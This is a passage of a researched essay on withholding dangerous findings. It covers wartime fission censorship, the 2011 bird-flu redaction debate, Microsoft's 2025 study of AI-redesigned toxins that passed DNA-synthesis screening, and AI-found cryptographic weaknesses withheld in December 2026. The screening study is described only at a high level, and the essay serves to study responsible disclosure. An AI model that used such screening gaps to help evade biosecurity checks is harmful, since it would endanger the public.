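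On 15 June, however, the journal printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley. They had made neptunium, the element that forms just before plutonium in Turner's series, and had not seen its connection to fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Until then, secrecy had depended on authors recognising the danger of their own work, or on Szilard hearing of it in time.

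Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a censorship committee in April at a meeting of the National Research Council, and the protests over neptunium helped win support for it. Breit asked journal editors to send him any paper on fission that might be sensitive. He circulated each one to a small committee and told the editor whether to print it. A limited number of researchers could still read the withheld papers, a form of tiered access. Breit told the editors that he expected the papers to be published eventually with their original dates, so the authors would not lose credit.

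The editors agreed. Ernest Lawrence, the head of Berkeley's radiation laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but the country was now "essentially on a war basis". German troops were then defeating France. Within a few weeks Breit's committee controlled all American publication on fission. Weart says physicists ran the system without government participation, although Smyth's list of members includes Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards and chairman of the government's uranium committee.

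In January and March 1941 Berkeley scientists submitted two papers reporting the discovery of plutonium. According to APS News (2024), the journal published them only after the war, when the physicist Edward Condon told Tate that more delay would "do actual harm in interfering with research". Smyth judged the review very successful. The review still formally existed in June 1945, but editors had almost nothing to refer to it because most American physicists had joined the war effort.

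### Whether the secrecy misled Germany

In January 1941 the German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested graphite and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. Germany pursued heavy water instead and never obtained enough. According to *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor programmes, Bothe's experiment had profound consequences for the German effort. Weart suggests that the course of the war might conceivably have changed if Fermi had published his value for carbon's neutron absorption.

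In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) checked this story against German wartime reports and recalculated the measurements. One German theorist had calculated that a reactor could work only if carbon's absorption was no higher than 7.8 millibarns, a unit for how likely a nucleus is to capture a neutron.

| Material | Wartime value (millibarns) | Corrected value (millibarns) |
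|---|---|---|
| German graphite that Bothe tested, 1941 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Ordinary American graphite, 1942 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Purified American graphite, 1942 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | 7.5 (Bothe, 1941), 4.9 (Fermi, 1942) | 3.2 |

Both countries relied on the same inaccurate figure for how carbon scatters neutrons, which inflated their results. But the German graphite really was worse, because it contained more boron, a strong neutron absorber, than any graphite Fermi's team considered. Bothe tried to allow for impurities by burning some graphite and measuring the ash, but much of the boron escapes during burning, so he attributed the boron's absorption to the carbon. Fermi had encountered the same puzzle about two weeks earlier.

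German physicists soon corrected part of the mistake. In April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle reported boron in the graphite that Bothe had used. The German army acknowledged the boron in its February 1942 review but still rejected graphite, because it considered purer carbon practically impossible to make. Germany's best graphite had depended on American petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining, and those imports had stopped in January 1940. Germany was also short of coke for making steel. The Americans found unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and used it in the first working reactor in December 1942.

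Fermi's measurement would not have given the Germans a new number either. In 1940 he obtained 3.0 for carbon, a value the German physicist Werner Heisenberg had already predicted in theory. Park and colleagues think Fermi's result was very likely due to errors in his method. An American measurement that agreed with Heisenberg might have led Bothe to suspect his graphite sooner, so secrecy may have delayed Germany by a few months, but it could not have caused the shortage of pure coke. Park and colleagues are convincing about what German industry could supply in 1942. It is harder to know what the army would have paid for if it had believed in 1940 that a graphite reactor was achievable.

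German secrecy also did damage. The army passed reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned directly of Hanle's result. Park and colleagues calculate that if Bothe had known of it and used a better scattering figure he adopted later, he could have arrived at 5.0 for carbon, almost exactly the value the Americans used.

The effect of withholding Turner's paper is harder to judge. Weart thinks the paper could have given the Germans an essential clue. But after McMillan and Abelson published, the only remaining secret was that their discovery led towards a bomb, and another physicist might have worked that out. British physicists were considering plutonium by December 1940, although by then they were exchanging some information with the Americans.

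### What silence and spies told the Soviet Union

Readers could see that the papers had stopped. In 1940 two Soviet physicists, Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. Hundreds of nuclear physicists had reason to care about this, yet no American response appeared. The bookseller Ptak quotes the Soviet physicist Igor Golovin on the lack of response. Early in 1942 Flerov, by then in the Soviet air force, looked through recent foreign journals and found no replies to his paper and no fission papers from the Americans who had led the field. He concluded that they were working in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

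Bostrom's warning about concealment applies here, since the lack of published fission papers told Flerov that the subject was important, without any leak. *Time* magazine even reported the "voluntary censorship" of scientific journals, and noted that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one. Breit's committee did allow harmless fission papers to be published, but evidently too few to hide the gap.

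Purchases could also reveal the work. No American customer had ever ordered as much graphite as Szilard wanted. Park and colleagues report that his enquiries aroused speculation at one supplier, and that he did not realise a physicist he dealt with there already knew why boron mattered in a reactor.

Flerov could infer from the silence that a secret existed, but Soviet intelligence needed spies to learn its contents. It had been receiving reports on British bomb research since the autumn of 1941, so Stalin's government did not depend on Flerov's letter. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists closely followed that design in building the first bomb they tested, in August 1949. Reviewing journal articles could not have prevented this leak, because Fuchs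 had authorised access to the work.

### Why the second attempt worked

Breit's plan was much like the one Szilard had cabled to Paris. Breit's succeeded partly because the war had persuaded people like Lawrence that the danger was real. Breit could also work through the National Research Council, whereas Szilard in 1939 had neither a job nor an official position. Because Breit worked through editors, he did not need each laboratory to judge correctly whether its own findings were safe.

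There were also fewer groups to persuade. By June 1940 British scientists had published nothing on fission for months, and the French fission researchers were escaping to Britain. American physicists could therefore stop most of the remaining publication on their own, without the international agreement that Szilard had failed to get. Soviet physicists were still publishing, but they had not yet made the discoveries that the Americans were withholding.

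The review delayed disclosure, but it could not keep the secret permanently. The bombs dropped on Japan in August 1945 showed every government that such a weapon was possible, an example of Bostrom's idea hazard. Smyth's history, published that month, described much of the science. The physicist John Manley (1950), who had worked on declassifying the American research, quoted a committee that did not believe concealing scientific information could help national security in the long term.

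AI developers would find Breit's method hard to copy, because each can publish on its own website without going through an editor. They can more easily copy his protection for authors, by recording when a researcher made a discovery and giving credit once it is safe to publish. They also face the problem that Flerov exposed, which is that when a company that has published regularly on a subject suddenly stops, its rivals may guess that it has found something. A company that wants to keep a finding secret would do better to limit what it publishes on the subject before it makes a breakthrough.

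## Biologists and dangerous findings: bird flu in 2011 and protein design in 2025

Breit's committee kept fission papers from the public but let some physicists read them. In December 2011 the US government proposed leaving details out of two papers on bird flu and sharing them only with selected people. It dropped the proposal about three months later, partly because nobody had found a workable way to decide who should hold the details and who could see them. When a team led by Microsoft researchers published a study of a weakness in biological security in 2025, an arrangement for sharing the details was already in place.

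### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that first infected people in Hong Kong in 1997. Between 2003 and the end of 2011, the World Health Organization (WHO) confirmed fewer than 600 human cases, and nearly 60% of those patients died. Some virologists thought the true death rate was much lower, because people with mild infections rarely get tested. Almost all the patients had caught H5N1 from birds. The virus did not spread easily between people, and scientists disagreed about whether it ever could.

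Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) tried to find out. Ron Fouchier led one at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each team produced a modified virus that could pass through the air between ferrets. Scientists use ferrets to study flu because the animals catch and transmit it much as people do. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

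The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. On 20 December 2011 it announced that the board had advised publishing the main conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board could not enforce this advice. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said his journal's response would depend on whether the government produced a plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them.

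In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of research to give governments time to discuss it, but the pause lasted a year.

### The arguments over redaction

Supporters of redaction argued that even a small chance of a pandemic outweighed the benefits of full publication. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, and Donald Henderson, who had led the WHO's campaign to eradicate smallpox, made this case in *Science* in February 2012. They doubted that the details would do much to protect the public, because laboratories in many affected countries analysed too few samples, too slowly, to give a useful warning if the same changes appeared in wild viruses.

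Kawaoka replied that some of the changes had already appeared in viruses circulating in nature. If a pandemic strain might arise naturally anyway, withholding the details could leave health officials less prepared without removing the danger. Peter Palese, a virologist in New York, recalled that in 2005 the same board had approved full publication of work reconstructing the 1918 pandemic virus. Other scientists then joined the research and found that existing vaccines and drugs offered some protection against the virus.

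Restricting who could read the research also raised a question of fairness. Indonesia had restricted its sharing of flu samples in 2007, complaining that foreign companies used them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In May 2011 the WHO's members had agreed that countries would share samples and receive some of the benefits in return. If American officials then decided who could read research on those viruses, countries might become less willing to send samples.

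The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Osterholm and Henderson described slow surveillance, which counted against publishing under Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions for when publication helps defenders. But the work also required rare skills and equipment, so few attackers could have used the details. Neither point settled how to weigh a small chance of a very large disaster against a modest improvement in preparedness.

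### Why redaction failed

On 16 and 17 February 2012 the WHO brought 22 people to Geneva to discuss the papers. They concluded that both should eventually appear in full, after a delay to explain the research to the public and review its safety. Many of those present were flu researchers, who had a professional interest in publication. But they also identified a practical problem that existed regardless of their interests, which was that laboratories around the world might need the missing details and nobody had a system for sending them.

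Such a system would have needed someone to hold the full papers, judge applicants and deal with recipients who passed the details on. It would also have had to satisfy the governments of countries where the virus was circulating. The participants did not think anyone could settle all this quickly enough.

American law made it harder to restrict the papers. Research that scientists intend to publish openly is generally exempt from US export controls. The papers could have lost that exemption if they were restricted, and scientists might then have needed a licence to send the details abroad. Members of the public could also have used the Freedom of Information Act to request any copies held by federal agencies.

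The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revisions of both papers. Fouchier's now made clear that ferrets infected through the air had not died, so the virus seemed less dangerous than many people had assumed from earlier accounts. The board voted to publish both papers in full, unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Osterholm later complained to the NIH that the meeting's organisers had favoured speakers who supported publication.

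The lack of a sharing system was therefore only one reason for the reversal. But without one, the board could no longer recommend publishing only the conclusions and sharing the rest with qualified scientists. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government required him to obtain an export licence.

The board had also intervened late, after Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011 and drafts had circulated among scientists. On 29 March 2012 the US government introduced a policy that required its agencies to review certain dangerous research before and during the work, when they could still change or stop it.

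### AI-designed proteins and DNA screening

A scientist who designs a protein on a computer usually needs DNA that encodes it before testing it in a laboratory. Companies that make DNA to order check who their customers are, and use software to compare orders with known dangerous sequences. The Microsoft study began in 2023, when Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether this software would recognise toxic proteins that AI had redesigned. Horvitz was preparing for a workshop on AI and biosecurity.

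The researchers started with the poison ricin and used freely available AI tools to generate thousands of variants on a computer. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Horvitz said that the variants got past the screening software at two large manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. The figure in the title of eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* refers to these first tests. According to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, the researchers contacted four companies, and virtually all the potentially harmful sequences passed screening.

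The team then expanded the test to 72 proteins (62 toxins and 10 viral proteins) to see whether a repair that worked for ricin would work for other proteins. The researchers predicted the shape of each AI-generated variant and compared it with the original protein's. They considered a variant more likely to function if the prediction looked reliable and the shapes were similar.

| Test | What the researchers tested | Result |
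|---|---|---|
| First test, 2023 | Thousands of ricin variants | Up to 100% passed screening at two companies |
| Wider test, before the repair | About 76,000 variants of 72 proteins | Results varied by tool, and one missed more than 75% |
| Wider test, after the repair | Variants judged more likely to work | The tools caught 97% on average |

The figures before and after the repair are not directly comparable. The 97% figure comes from a preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. It is an average across the tools and covers only the variants that seemed more likely to work. Those variants matter most, but one tool can be weak even when the average is high, and an attacker could choose to order from a company that uses it.

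The study also did not establish whether any of the variants would have been toxic, because the team made none of the proteins, as Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* points out. A follow-up by Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, addresses this question with harmless proteins as stand-ins. The original study found a real hole in a safeguard, but few people, if any, had tried to exploit it. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist, told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to order malicious proteins.

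### A confidential repair

The researchers showed their first results to a few trusted contacts, including people in government. The Tech reports that Greg McKelvey, then a biosecurity official at the White House's National Security Council, told them they probably should not distribute their paper. Another White House official called the finding the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, borrowing a term for a software flaw defenders do not yet know about.

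Horvitz's team treated it as one. It assembled a group modelled on the emergency response teams that handle software flaws, with members from DNA manufacturers, makers of screening tools and biosecurity organisations. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the group worked confidentially for 10 months. Wittmann said that the major screening platforms had an initial repair within a week or two. The group spent much of the remaining time improving the repair and testing whether it worked on other proteins.

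Around July 2024 the team disclosed the flaw to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of more than 40 companies and organisations in 10 countries. Many of its members compete, but they cooperate on screening because misuse of any company's DNA could harm them all. They learned of the flaw and received the repair at the same time. Diggans, who chairs the consortium, said its members were grateful.

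Because of the delay, manufacturers outside the original group kept taking orders for months without knowing about the flaw. Telling them sooner would have let them check suspicious orders by hand, but it would also have given more people a chance to leak the flaw before a reliable repair existed. Waiting was probably the smaller risk because almost nobody was trying to order dangerous proteins, though it would have been harder to justify if someone had already been exploiting the flaw.

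### Deciding what to publish

Deciding what to publish took much longer than the repair. Wittmann said that the team wrote its first paper within a month, then spent one and a half to nearly two years working out what to include and how to release it. Some experts advised the team that nobody should share such information because misuse could be catastrophic, while others thought that nobody could build defences without it.

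Scientists were also debating how much secrecy biosecurity could justify. In January 2024, while the repair was still confidential, David Baker and George Church argued in *Protein design meets biosecurity* (Baker and Church, 2024) that journals and funders should discourage scientists from using biosecurity as an excuse to withhold new methods. Baker had helped Horvitz organise the 2023 workshop. Baker and Church wanted manufacturers to screen and record every sequence they made, so that the main safeguard would apply when a digital design becomes a physical object. Wittmann also prefers such safeguards to restrictions on AI design tools, because the same tool can design a medicine or a poison.

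In December 2024, the authors released a preprint that left out sensitive details. When they submitted the study to *Science*, reviewers asked for some of those details. The authors therefore needed a way to let other scientists check the work without making all of the details public.

The researchers decided what to withhold by asking how much each piece of information would help someone who wanted to do harm, given what was already public. The AI tools were free to download, so a determined person could repeat some of the work anyway. Because of this comparison, they could publish more than they had in the preprint. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author, said other scientists found the paper more convincing than earlier warnings because it contained data.

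*Science* published the study in October 2025, and Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *The Paraphrase Project*, provide its summary and supplementary material. The authors divided what they withheld into three tiers:

- The redesigned protein sequences.
- The same sequences, with a record of which ones the screening tools had caught.
- The computer code the team had used.

### How the tiered access works

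The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit where Alexanian is technical lead, controls access to all three tiers. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and reason for wanting the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality.

Alexanian said IBBIS wants most scientists who have a good reason for access to get it. It tells rejected applicants why it refused them, and they can reply if they think it made a mistake. Someone without an institution can apply by explaining why they have none. These rules make it harder for IBBIS to favour well-connected researchers, although its committee still makes the final decision.

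IBBIS can release the material publicly if the danger falls, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the programme indefinitely. Microsoft believes *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for an information hazard.

IBBIS described the system as a pilot. Judging whether it works would require knowing how many people applied, how long they waited, why some were refused, and whether anyone used the restricted material to repeat or improve the work. Even a good record on those points might not reveal a leak, because a recipient who broke the agreement would have reason to hide it.

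Cooperation among the people who maintain screening tools has continued beyond Microsoft's project. *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* (Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi, 2026) describes the work of the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which maintains a shared definition of dangerous sequences. Its members have responded together to several possible flaws, including the one Microsoft found and another from a study led by Ben-Gurion University in Israel. They now have data-sharing agreements based on standard cybersecurity practice and are setting up a permanent working group. The paper does not report how many researchers have used the tiered access or what they did with it.

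### What had changed since 2011

The most important difference was that the second flaw could be repaired. Once manufacturers had updated their software, the team could describe the flaw publicly at much lower risk. Nobody could distribute an equivalent repair for H5N1. A vaccine for a new strain takes months to produce and must reach people all over the world, so delaying publication by a few more months would still have left people unprotected.

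The protein researchers also had fewer people to inform, and they could reach much of the industry through one consortium. The bird flu researchers would have had to reach health officials and laboratories in every country where the virus might appear, including countries that distrusted American control. Tiered access becomes less useful as more people need the secret.

Horvitz's team kept the finding confidential from the start and considered publication while repairs were under way. In the bird flu case, the board first recommended redaction after the papers had reached the journals and some of the results were already known. The protein researchers could also give the restricted material to a non-profit, which is not subject to the Freedom of Information Act. For the bird flu papers, the US government was still trying to create a system for restricted access while two journals waited.

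An organisation like IBBIS might have saved the redaction plan in 2012, since Alberts had asked for almost exactly what IBBIS provides. But its task would have been harder, because it would have had to satisfy export rules in several countries, serve far more applicants and persuade governments that it was independent of the United States. A leak could also have done much more damage, because the bird flu papers described viruses that had already spread between animals, while the restricted protein data mainly saves effort for someone who could use public tools. So the Microsoft project's success does not show that tiered access is safe for the most dangerous findings.

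The repair may not last either. Diggans said in 2025 that the AI tools in the study were already two years old, and he would like the test repeated every six months. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre expected it to be harder to recognise dangerous proteins that have no known natural counterpart. Software that looks for similarities to known threats will be less useful against those.

AI developers face a similar problem when one jailbreak works on several companies' models. Alexanian and colleagues found that flaws in biological screening also tend to affect several tools at once, because the tools rely on the same science and public data. A developer that finds such a flaw cannot protect everyone by fixing only its own product. The Frontier Model Forum gives its members a channel to share information about biological risks, but DNA manufacturers and the makers of screening tools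 need some of the same warnings. Alexanian wants AI developers to have a standing way to alert these manufacturers and toolmakers before publishing, so that the next team does not have to spend more than a year designing one.

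## Cryptographic findings withheld in December 2026

In late 2026 AI companies found weaknesses affecting cryptography, the mathematics that keeps digital information secret and shows who sent it, and reported them to the US government. These weaknesses will take far longer to repair than the one in DNA screening software, whose makers had a first repair within a week or two. By 4 December neither the companies nor the government had told the public which systems were at risk.

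Almost every digital connection now uses encryption, as the cryptographer Chris Peikert explains in Zeteo's *Is AI About to Break Encryption?* An encryption algorithm scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. The algorithm is secure as long as nobody can solve a particular mathematical problem in a reasonable time. For RSA, one of the most widely used algorithms, the problem is to find the two very large prime numbers whose product is a given number. A fast solution to this problem would endanger everyone who uses RSA, whereas a programming mistake in one company's version endangers that company's customers.

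### What Anthropic published

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers containing results that unreleased Claude models had found. The main paper concerned post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Quantum computers are still largely experimental, but a powerful one could solve the mathematical problem RSA relies on and others like it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has standardised several post-quantum algorithms. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

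Anthropic's models found a way for a quantum computer to solve some lattice problems faster than any known method. It is faster only for keys much larger than those in use. At today's sizes it is considerably slower than the old methods, according to TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026). Anthropic still recommends both algorithms but said it was somewhat less confident in their mathematics over the long run.

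Anthropic showed the work to the US government and several outside cryptographers before publishing. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 researchers, then assessed it. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports the group's estimate that breaking today's encryption this way would take at least a 302-digit number of quantum operations. The group also thought it reasonable to expect improvements. Because the papers are public, other cryptographers can check both judgements.

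### What the government announced

Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, said leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting some cryptographic systems in use. The agency called the threat significant and urged the operators of the most sensitive military and intelligence networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms.

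The NSA issued a second statement jointly with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and a White House office, that of the National Cyber Director. The three agencies had assessed the discoveries with the technology companies involved and concluded that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the agencies did not name the affected systems, and they expected criminals and foreign adversaries to gain similar AI capabilities.

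A few hours later Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly backed the call to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards as soon as possible. ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." He could not yet give all the details, but said researchers had given the industry time to act before any techniques became public. On 3 December officials met companies that had signed the White House accord on AI and repeated that there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

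The agencies' wording is consistent with a significant threat that is immediate but narrow, or widespread but some years away. It is also consistent with a threat to information that adversaries have already collected but cannot yet read.

### What newspapers reported

The withheld discoveries are apparently not the ones Anthropic published. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that a US official told the Wall Street Journal the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery, but would not name the companies behind it. The Financial Times attributed the warning to unpublished breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

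The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked both companies some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Any further work would take place in a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. The Financial Times reported the same request. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* that the NSA had reportedly spent months testing cryptographic standards with AI and was keeping those results secret too.

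OpenAI may already have become cautious on its own. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's models to attack encryption because a major breakthrough could "melt the internet" (cited in The Standard, *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*).

| Claim | Source | Status on 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use | NSA and two other agencies | Official |
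| The discoveries pose no immediate and widespread threat | The same agencies, after consulting the companies | Official, but outsiders cannot check it |
| They differ from Anthropic's published result | An unnamed US official, and the Financial Times | Reported |
| OpenAI and Anthropic made them | Financial Times | Reported |
| The NSA asked both companies to pause research | New York Times and Financial Times | Reported, and neither confirmed nor denied by those involved |
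| Which algorithms are affected, how badly, and when the details will appear | Nobody has said | Unknown |

The NSA's technical guidance does not establish that any particular algorithm has been broken. It told operators to find and remove several methods that the agency had never approved for government use, including some that protect websites, software and cryptocurrencies. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that the guidance does not claim anyone has broken or weakened these methods. It even allows larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with a 3,072-bit key, as a temporary measure.

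### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated disclosure of an ordinary software flaw usually follows these steps:

1. The finder privately gives the software's maker enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
2. The maker confirms the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a patch.
3. If several products have the same flaw, the finder or a neutral coordinator brings in the other makers. They agree on an embargo, a date before which nobody will speak publicly.
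4. The makers release their patches together, with a reference number that lets users check whether they have the right one.
5. The finder publishes the details, sometimes after a further delay so that more users can install the patch.

A deadline stops a maker from leaving its customers exposed indefinitely. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally allows 45 days, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90. A finder may publish sooner if criminals are already using the flaw, because publishing then helps users more than it helps attackers.

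Once a patch is out, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed, so users have to install the patch quickly. When critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, became public in October 2026, US agencies told organisations to update immediately or take their systems offline (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Critical flaws in ubiquitous website software draw urgent warning from NSA, FBI*). A website's owner could follow that advice the same day.

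### Why a broken algorithm takes years to replace

No single company can patch an encryption algorithm for everyone. The sender and recipient of a message both need software that supports the new algorithm before either can abandon the old one. A bank that stopped supporting the old algorithm too early would cut off customers with old phones and shops with old card terminals. So organisations usually support both algorithms for years, and during that time an attacker may be able to trick two computers into using the weaker one.

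Many organisations also don't know everywhere they use an algorithm. It may be in a program they bought from a supplier that has since closed, or in the chip of a passport, a car or an industrial controller. Post-quantum algorithms tend to need larger keys or signatures, and owners have to replace older devices that can't handle them. The NSA once estimated that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach all national security systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

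Replacing a flawed algorithm can be slow even when nobody keeps the flaw secret. In 2005, Chinese researchers published a theoretical weakness in SHA-1, an algorithm that programs use to check that nobody has altered a file. A team from Google and a Dutch research institute demonstrated a practical attack in 2017. In 2022, NIST gave government agencies until the end of 2030 to stop using SHA-1, 25 years after the theoretical weakness was published.

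The United States had already started moving to post-quantum cryptography. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 requires agencies to switch key exchange in their most important systems by 2030 and digital signatures by 2031, and to complete the move by 2035. After the December warning, Cloudflare brought its own target forward to 2027.

Even a completed migration can't protect messages that an adversary has already copied. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read it later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a rule for this danger. Let x be the number of years that information must stay secret, y the number of years needed to replace the old algorithm, and z the number of years until an adversary can break that algorithm. If x + y is greater than z, the adversary will be able to read some information while it still needs to be secret.

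Suppose a government's messages must stay secret for ten years, replacing the algorithm that encrypts them takes five years, and an adversary will be able to break that algorithm eight years from now. Ten plus five exceeds eight by seven, so seven years of messages are exposed. These are the messages from the past two years, which nobody can now protect, and those from the next five. If the government replaces the algorithm in two years instead of five, the exposed period falls to four years.

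The usual 90-day embargo is much too short, because it covers only about 5% of a five-year migration. If the finders publish on schedule, most users will still depend on the old algorithm, but waiting for everyone to finish means keeping a secret for years while telling more and more people whose help they need. Prince's account suggests a compromise in which the finders brief a few companies that can protect many users at once, everyone else receives instructions without reasons, and publication comes later.

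### The case for withholding the details

A serious cryptographic finding is a bad candidate for immediate publication under Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions for when publication favours defenders. A countermeasure exists, but defenders can't distribute it quickly. If the method were practical, a capable attacker might use it within weeks. Even an impractical method could be dangerous to publish, because other researchers with powerful AI models might improve it before users had adopted the countermeasure.

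Users can also protect themselves without knowing the details. A hospital's engineers would install the same NIST algorithms whether the weakness was in one older algorithm or five. Quantum computers already gave them a reason to switch, so officials could recommend the change without drawing attention to a specific target. A warning to abandon a single, previously trusted algorithm would have revealed much more.

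Under Mosca's rule, using secrecy to delay an attacker by a year shortens the exposed period by a year, as does finishing the migration a year sooner. But secrecy can also slow the migration, because organisations may doubt a warning that comes without an explanation. If they finish a year later as a result, delaying the attacker by a year gains nothing. The case for secrecy therefore depends partly on whether people act on warnings they cannot check.

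### Objections to withholding them

An engineer who can replace a tenth of an organisation's systems this year needs to know which tenth to choose. The general advice is to move everything, but CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* notes that this is not always easy, cheap or quick. Without details, the engineer may spend the year on systems that were never in danger. Investors can't price the risk either, and Faisal reports that the week's warnings rattled cryptocurrency markets. The companies that have the facts could profit from them, or benefit if people think their models are more powerful than they really are.

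Rumours spread before the official warning. On 24 November Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert at the University of Texas, wrote on his blog that he had heard many rumours of a breakthrough that would break RSA, but did not know how much to believe them. He later struck the comment out. Four days later an app developer claimed to have heard that a lab had cracked RSA with a 2,048-bit key, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard the same from a few people. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) traces these rumours and quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that the companies' silence had made the episode "a clown show".

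Anthropic could have avoided some of this confusion, because the result it was preparing to publish did not threaten any system in use. Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, saw little reason to keep it secret for so long. His objection is persuasive for the lattice papers, but it does not apply to a discovery that affects current systems.

Partial disclosure may also help attackers. Attentive readers can infer from a sudden call for action that there is something to find, just as they could from the missing fission papers. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky worked secretly with software makers to fix a flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. When they released the patches that July, he asked other researchers not to speculate about the details for a month. One of them published a largely correct guess after 13 days.

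In 2026 the clues came from several sources. An Anthropic security engineer linked to the review group's website the day before publication, then had to explain that his post was not an announcement. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi said he had seen a "very significant" result that did not concern RSA. A government with its own AI models could use such remarks to decide where to search, even if each remark was harmless by itself or meant to calm people. Its models could try many possibilities in the time a human researcher would need for one.

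Theft is a more direct danger. The Financial Times reported on 4 December that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale of security from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. If the report is right, foreign intelligence services might steal the findings while banks and hospitals still had no access to them. Those services are also the most likely to have stored years of encrypted messages.

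Independent experts can't check the government's reassurance. The agencies and companies that made the assessment know the most about the findings, but they all have an interest in avoiding panic, and the companies might face claims for damages if they misjudged the danger. The review of Anthropic's lattice result suggests a partial remedy. A panel of independent cryptographers could read the withheld work in confidence and publish its own judgement of how urgent the danger is. Users would still have to trust the panel, but its members would have less reason to exaggerate or understate the danger.

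Users outside the United States have another reason for doubt, because the agency urging them to change their encryption also tries to read foreign communications.

### The secret behind the Data Encryption Standard

The NSA had helped keep a cryptographic discovery secret before. In the early 1970s the US government asked for an encryption algorithm that banks and other businesses could use. IBM proposed one, the NSA advised on it, and in 1977 it became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES.

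By 1974 IBM's designers had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a general method for attacking ciphers like the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The NSA already knew of it, according to Steven Levy's history *Crypto* (2001). IBM strengthened DES against the method and, after talking to the NSA, agreed not to explain the design. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, confirmed this in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and Its Strength Against Attacks* (1994). He wrote that an explanation would have revealed a technique that worked against many ciphers, and so weakened the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography.

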